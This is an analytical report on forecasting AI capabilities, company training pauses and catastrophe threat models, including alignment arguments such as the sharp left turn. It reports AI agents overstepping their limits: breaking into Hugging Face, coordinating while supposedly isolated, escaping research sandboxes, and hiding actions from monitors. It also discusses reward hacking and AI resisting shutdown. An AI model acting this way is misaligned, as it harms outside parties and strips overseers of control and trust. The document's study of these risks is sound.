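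### The pauses and the model that OpenAI held back

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The decision followed both the preliminary finding about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The capability warning probably contributed to the pause, but nobody can say how much.

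The next pause came after something had already gone wrong. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no route the agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

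The eleven-day pause led to the repair of serious weaknesses, which counts in favour of pausing, but some may not have been found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

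The rules for resuming were also unfinished. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Three days before it resumed training, it was still working on a framework for this documentation. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

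OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These results led OpenAI to give up the launch, which is what should happen under step 4. But OpenAI found the problem in a finished model, so this is stronger evidence that it will act on problems it observes than that it will act on forecasts.

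### Anthropic's changing position on pausing

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is reasonable in one way, because if a rival is only a few weeks behind, a company that stops will delay the dangerous ability by only a few weeks, and the rival may be less careful with it. But companies that follow the same predictable trend are likely to approach a threshold together, so the exception applies when a warning is most likely to need a response.

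By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the whole industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing more in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to limit how fast they improve their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop. He considers one infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

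The second essay also announced a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. Meanwhile, it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making future models more capable. The company says no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is a better example of acting on foresight than either of OpenAI's pauses.

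Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, is sceptical of the delay because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day that training starts, so they can't check that the delay happened. Anthropic had also mentioned it in October, as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay hadn't yet stopped it from releasing a product. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also mentions a longer delay that attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

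Independent evaluators working inside the company could answer part of this objection. Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, which the company can end. He concedes that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

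### How much time a delay buys

Six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because the company's researchers keep working and can use what they learn when training begins. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the median delay is only two or three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

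A waiting period has a larger effect in the same model because it slows the use of AI to improve AI. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

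The model may be wrong, but the distinction is useful for judging the 2026 record. A pause can be valuable because of what people do during it, as when OpenAI used 11 days to find holes in its defences. But a pause of a week or two does very little to postpone a dangerous ability. Even a complete two-week stop in progress would last only about a ninth of a four-month doubling time.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States doesn't have that much of a lead over China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei puts more weight on domestic rules and developers' choices. They disagree largely about how long the safety work will take, and better forecasts of what models can do wouldn't settle that.

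### Predictable returns attract investment

The growth rate, which the formula has so far held fixed, depends partly on how much companies spend, and predictability affects that spending. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A developer can estimate a model's cost precisely before training it. If some valuable use of the model improves smoothly as loss falls, the developer can also estimate the return, whereas investors in most speculative research have neither estimate.

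Ganguli and colleagues describe scaling laws as changing AI development from trial and error to something closer to engineering, and they expected rapid development to follow. About a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, companies in the United States, China, Israel and South Korea released a burst of similar models. Scaling laws were one reason, but Ganguli and colleagues also list scientific curiosity and prestige, and GPT-3 itself had shown that such a model was possible. They don't try to measure how much of the spending on these models came from predictability.

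Investors also need an easier forecast than safety teams do. A company that sells a general assistant can earn a return if the model gets better on average, even if nobody knows which tasks will improve, but preventing a cyberattack requires knowing when one particular ability will arrive. A curve of average performance can therefore give investors enough confidence to pay for the next model, even though the safety team can learn little from it about what that model will be able to do.

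Faster spending would also shorten any warning. Suppose confidence in future returns brings in enough money to cut the doubling time from seven months to four. An alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level would then give eight months of warning instead of 14. Predictability could still be worth having, since eight months of warning is better than none. That depends on how much predictability speeds up development and whether anyone uses the eight months, and there is little evidence on either.

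### Preparing with the same forecasts

The reply is that governments and safety teams can use the same curves as investors. A developer that can budget for a model two years ahead can also budget for its security. Despite their doubts about tests, Barnett and Thiergart think tests can give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate, show people how criminals might misuse models, and give governments a shared set of facts for making decisions. A government can start improving a power grid's defences without knowing the exact month in which a model will be able to attack it.

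OpenAI has proposed building this into common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, summarised in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build a model beyond an agreed threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, and the safeguards for the first would concern how reliably people can monitor what a model is doing.

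Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. If a model's loss is L, its perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4 and a loss of 1.9 to about 6.7. Because scaling laws predict loss, developers could use them to predict when a model will reach a perplexity threshold far more accurately than they can predict when it will gain a specific ability. They could then start work on the safeguards early.

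But perplexity is an average, like loss, so a model could gain a dangerous ability well before it reached the threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, which would help detect dangerous abilities but bring back the difficulty of forecasting them.

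Some measures need less warning. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that rules based on capability tests can't protect the public alone, because models may have untested abilities. It suggests adding legal liability and controls on computing hardware. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful about dangers that no regulator has named. Lifland similarly prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap doesn't require anyone to forecast or detect a particular ability, but it would also slow harmless research.

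Common rules would also make it easier for a company to act on a warning. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other companies were applying comparable standards. If every company had to meet the same standard, a careful company would lose less by pausing. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do if a company ignored them.

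## What the answer means for each threat model

Step 5 is the claim that predictable growth lowers the risk of catastrophe. All else being equal, it probably does, but how much depends on the kind of catastrophe. A forecast that helps a great deal against a criminal with a capable model may be almost no help against a slow transfer of power from people to machines.

### One ability and one user

Forecasts of average performance help least against misuse. An attacker only needs a model that can do whatever the attacker can't, not one that is good at most things. The behaviour of the average user doesn't matter much either. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, a service with 500 million users has 500 such people.

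The developer also has to foresee every ability that would be enough for an attack, because the attacker needs only one that the developer missed. If there are 20 such abilities, and the developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of foreseeing each in time, the chance of foreseeing all 20 is only 12 per cent. Real forecasting errors often share a cause, such as faster progress than anyone expected, so a developer who misses one ability may well miss several.

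Even a developer who foresees the ability can't easily make the model withhold it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker trying to trick a company's employee. The attacker might have a model scan social media profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive email. Each request could come from an honest marketing department, and only the attacker's own software, which joins the steps, reveals the purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model. For example, filters, browser warnings and staff training help protect against fraudulent emails, and checks on what people buy help protect against biological weapons.

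Such defences take time to build but don't require a precise forecast. A software company that expects models to become good at exploiting flaws next year can start fixing its products now, even if it doesn't know the month. Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose lasting limits on who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that limits concentrate power and leave defenders without good tools. A short head start for defenders fits their view better, since they think AI generally helps people find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

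The average trend helps estimate how long a head start can last. Bengio and colleagues estimate that computing efficiency grows roughly threefold a year. At that rate, training a model that only the richest companies can train today will take about a ninth of the computing power in two years and a twenty-seventh in three. Defenders can plan around that estimate without knowing which of the model's abilities will be dangerous.

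Narayanan and Kapoor go further on biology, arguing that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about such weapons is already online. They are right that controls on materials work wherever the information comes from. But an AI model can also discuss a failed experiment with the person who ran it and suggest what went wrong, which a web page can't do. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from this kind of help, though the models it tested are already old.

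### The sharp left turn

The University of Bath was mainly trying to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI. The theory that most directly contradicts its argument appeared two years earlier, in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which predicts that AI will eventually take a "sharp left turn". Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects some team to build a system that generalises far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that its alignment would fail at the same time, so it would stop pursuing what its developers intended.

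He expects abilities to generalise because training on very different tasks teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately. A system that reasons badly will fail at all of them, so training keeps correcting its reasoning. Nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers intended. A capable system could pursue almost any goal, and it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever that goal is.

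Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to accept shutdown in video games, avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly generalise to the wider world, but its willingness to accept shutdown doesn't.

If Soares is right, steps 2, 3 and 4 fail together. The developer's trends would stop being useful at the jump, and its safety tests would have measured behaviour that didn't last. This also makes the theory hard to test. Soares admits that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels.

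A sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that people far outperform other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains.

### Does human evolution count as evidence?

Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish to spread their genes. These drives served reproduction well enough until people became clever enough to invent contraception.

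In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope agrees that humans made a sudden leap, but attributes it to a cause that AI development lacks. He argues that animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die and pass on only their genes, and that humans escaped this limit when they began passing on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

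AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and use much more for the next one. Reusing all the computation from earlier models would therefore produce a far smaller gain than culture did. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

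His argument depends on how likely the human leap would have been without a general tendency towards sharp left turns. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that this tendency exists, and assume that if it does, it would certainly have produced the leap. If culture would have produced the leap anyway, the leap is no evidence for the tendency, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the leap had only a 50 per cent chance of happening without the tendency, the probability rises to 67 per cent.

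Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes the second view in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people deliberately maximised their number of descendants. Anyone who learned of that history would surely worry less about AI, so he thinks the real history should make us worry more. This is a good reply if the imagined history was possible, but people who share Pope's view of culture will think it wasn't.

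Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what could cause a sudden leap in AI. Pope accepts that AI systems might speed up AI research, or gather their own new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave time for experiments. He also expects alignment methods to keep working, because existing methods have mostly survived changes in how developers build models. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble culture, in which people work out better ways to teach other people. A transition of a few years would still be extremely fast compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation or the millennia of farming. Everyone agrees that the alignment methods work reasonably well on current models, but pessimists claim they will fail on much more capable ones.

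Pope's history may also be wrong. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, another online reply, points out that animals already pass on learning in several ways, including imitation. About a tenth of the neurons in certain parts of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Given this capacity for imitation, it would be surprising if evolution had left the huge benefits of transmitting knowledge unused until humans appeared. The leap might have depended on a single chance innovation, such as symbolic language. That would make a sudden change in AI harder to rule out, but it isn't strong evidence for one. The reply expresses scepticism about drawing confident conclusions from evolution in either direction.

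Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI, but still thinks a sharp left turn is possible. He thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but neglects how they are selected and accumulated. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires people or machines to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. When he wrote, he thought publicly available models couldn't do all three to any significant degree, but he warned that this might soon change.

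He tells a story in which a demigod called Ev takes the place of evolution and designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them sensible drives, checks that they behave well in prehistoric Africa and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. Humans still have the drives she gave them, but they have used their knowledge to create options that weren't there when she checked their behavior. An AI that makes its own discoveries could similarly create situations that its developers never considered.

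Developers can supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised humanity. Optimists add that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to produce. Most of us couldn't make a plague, but we know we don't want one, and an AI could learn that preference before it learned any dangerous biology. Byrnes accepts that this would help if the preference stayed reliable as the AI's ideas and options changed. He doubts it would stay reliable if people gave the AI enough independence to make its own discoveries.

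Pope's criticism weakens human history as evidence for a sudden leap, but it doesn't show that models will stay aligned. The experiments in which training on a little bad advice made models broadly malicious are more relevant to whether alignment will last, because they use developers' own training methods.

### Why difficult work may require goals

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) reach a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. Both worked at MIRI but say the views are their own. They start from the work people want AI to do, such as curing cancer or running a scientific project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

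Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance, so a developer can only describe the desired outcome. The AI has to overcome obstacles that its training didn't cover. It can't memorise a solution to every possible obstacle, so it must be able to work out new solutions. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI that can reliably do this will behave as though it has a goal.

They define a goal of this kind mathematically. If a is the AI's early actions, s is the later state of the world and g is whether the AI achieved its goal, then

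MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps us predict another, and ε is a small number. Once we know the later state of the world, we learn almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded by looking at its actions. If the goal is to cure a patient, for example, we only need to examine the patient. But we have to look at the AI's actions to know whether it obeyed a rule such as "never lie".

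An AI can have goals and rules at the same time, but Barnett and Gillen expect simple rules to be unreliable. An AI that must never say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Like Marks with his thumbs-up button, they also argue that training on behaviour doesn't determine a system's goals precisely. They don't assume that the AI is superintelligent or pursues its goal perfectly.

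This argument is compatible with step 1 as a description of current models. Barnett and Gillen say that AI can safely do simpler work, such as writing relatively simple code. In their view, the limitation that makes a system safe, that it can only extend familiar examples, also prevents it from doing the most valuable research, so companies have a strong incentive to build something else.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from pursuing a task to pursuing a dangerous goal. A large scientific project could divide its work among many AI systems with narrow jobs, while people choose the direction. Barnett and Gillen reply that waiting for people to direct all the learning would make the work much less efficient. They may be right, but society could choose to accept that. Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but think their report probably contains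 mistakes that could change its conclusions.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2024, Tayyar Madabushi dismissed the fear that a model would do something completely unexpected and dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber skills. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that agents OpenAI thought it had isolated had been exchanging messages. The research model that reached the internet in September and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

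These reports contradict the broad claim that models won't behave unexpectedly, but they are weaker evidence that models gain unexpected abilities. OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February, so anyone who had read its assessments knew the models might be able to break into a real company. People failed to predict that the agents would do so during a test. The coordination between hundreds of agents comes closer to a new ability, because tests of a single agent wouldn't reveal it.

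Because the Bath team's later papers exclude agents, these incidents don't refute its theory, but the theory offers no reassurance about them either.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. If so, the attack looks more like an extreme case of reward hacking than the start of a sharp left turn. The agents' abilities didn't suddenly extend to every field, and OpenAI stopped them. But the incident fits one part of Barnett and Gillen's argument, because the agents seem to have pursued an outcome past the limits people had set.

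Predictability still helps somewhat against loss of control. If abilities grow gradually, developers see failures in weaker systems before they build stronger ones, as they did in 2026. The benefit disappears if the first serious failure is too large to correct, or if the weaker systems fail for different reasons than the stronger ones would.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of AI abilities extend a past trend. If AI begins to do a large share of AI research, better models will help researchers build the next models faster, and the trend may no longer apply.

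*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. In the paper's models, whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent improvement in models raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in research output improves the next models by 0.8 per cent. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.4, so an initial improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and the gains eventually total about 17 per cent. If the product were 1.2, the successive gains would be 10, 12 and 14.4 per cent, and would keep growing until something weakened the loop.

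Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, since AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. Such an acceleration would look dramatic to AI companies but might have little effect on anyone else.

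The capability trend may give a late warning of AI self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed into further improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also have other causes, so a steep curve doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. When companies share improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single company is.

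People could easily miss that growth is speeding up. Suppose a model's abilities double in four months, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first two doublings take 7.2 months instead of eight, and nobody could confidently distinguish that difference from ordinary variation. Ten doublings take 18 months instead of 40. An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level would give 7.2 months of warning if it went off at the start, but less than two months if it went off after six doublings.

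Developers have begun to measure AI's part in their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work that AI leads is not the same as the increase in speed. If AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. At 26 per cent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. Barnett and Gillen use similar arithmetic to say that a thirtyfold increase means AI is doing 97 per cent of the work. Real gains could be smaller, because people have to check what AI produces, or larger, if AI makes possible research that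 nobody would otherwise have tried.

Developers have not reported a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. METR's time horizons started growing faster around 2024, but Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research even at the start of 2026, so this kind of feedback can hardly explain a change two years earlier.

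The existing trends therefore remain useful for now, partly as a baseline for noticing an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* recommends measuring the feedback directly, including how long each development cycle takes and how much of an improvement carries over to the next model. These measurements could give more warning than benchmark scores, but companies would have to share them because a regulator can't observe most of this work from outside.

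### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without an attack, an escape or a sudden improvement in AI. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then decide whom to hire. A government might let AI decide benefit claims, then direct policing. Each decision to use AI this way could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little influence over the institutions they depend on.

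Suppose an organisation hands 5 per cent of its remaining human decisions to AI every year. After 14 years, people make about half of the organisation's decisions, and after 30 years about a fifth. Anyone could forecast this from the first few years, but there is no dangerous threshold at which to stop. A manager who refuses to delegate may lose business to a competitor who doesn't. The forecast could speed up the process, since companies that expect AI to become more reliable will invest earlier in replacing staff.

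Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping a person in charge of every decision usually means that the person approves decisions without properly checking them, or that the system becomes so slow that a less safe one replaces it. They prefer audits, live monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and expect more and more people to work on controlling AI. They think markets will encourage this because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

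There is good reason to expect companies to fix unreliable systems. This is less reassuring about gradual loss of human influence, because companies will delegate most to the systems that work well. An AI that runs a company profitably and makes few errors could leave its employees, customers and neighbours with less say than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a takeover, and an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society. They think slow harms, such as inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press, are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but matter more than the dramatic scenarios. They use social media to show how hard such harms are to control. People can usually identify what went wrong in a car crash, but researchers still dispute how much damage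 recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

Slow growth leaves time for laws and public debate, but people will use that time only if they agree that they are losing something. They may disagree about this even when everyone accepts the forecast.

### The case for slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the strongest general reason to think that society can cope. Even if AI methods improve suddenly, they argue, it takes time to build useful products from them and get people to adopt those products. Factories took almost 40 years to benefit much from electricity after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

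Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. An AI usually has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero.

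Because they think risks are hard to identify in advance, they put more weight on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They recommend stronger cyber defences, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of accidents. None of these requires predicting which ability a model will gain next, which is a substantial advantage over a policy built around capability thresholds. Most of the measures would be worthwhile even if their view of AI is wrong.

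The argument that slow diffusion protects us is most convincing for accidents in hospitals, banks and other established institutions. It is much less relevant to misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Slow diffusion also didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while a developer was testing its agents. An agent with access to computers can harm outsiders before its developer has sold it to anyone, although Narayanan and Kapoor think most risk comes from deploying AI.

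AI companies also adopt their own tools unusually fast. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, and they note that the need for new ideas and computing power could still limit progress. But slow adoption in cautious fields like hospitals won't slow down an AI company that uses AI to write code.

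They acknowledge that their recommendations conflict with those of people who fear superintelligence. Spreading powerful AI widely could make society more resilient if AI remains an ordinary technology, but it could also make a dangerous system harder to contain. They recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course, which again requires someone to notice in time that the trend has changed.

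| Threat model | Steps it relies on | Benefit of predictability | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Steps 3 and 4, applied to each dangerous ability | Time to limit access and strengthen defences | One missed ability, or one determined user who gets past the safeguards |
| Loss of control | Steps 1 to 4, including control of behaviour in new situations | A chance to find failures in weaker systems first | Goals that seem safe in tests but fail later, or known abilities that agents use in unexpected ways |
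| Automated AI research | Step 2, with a growth rate that stays fairly stable | A baseline for noticing acceleration | Feedback that shortens warnings before the trend visibly changes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Step 4, especially the willingness to act | Time for laws and public debate | Many sensible decisions that together leave people with little power |
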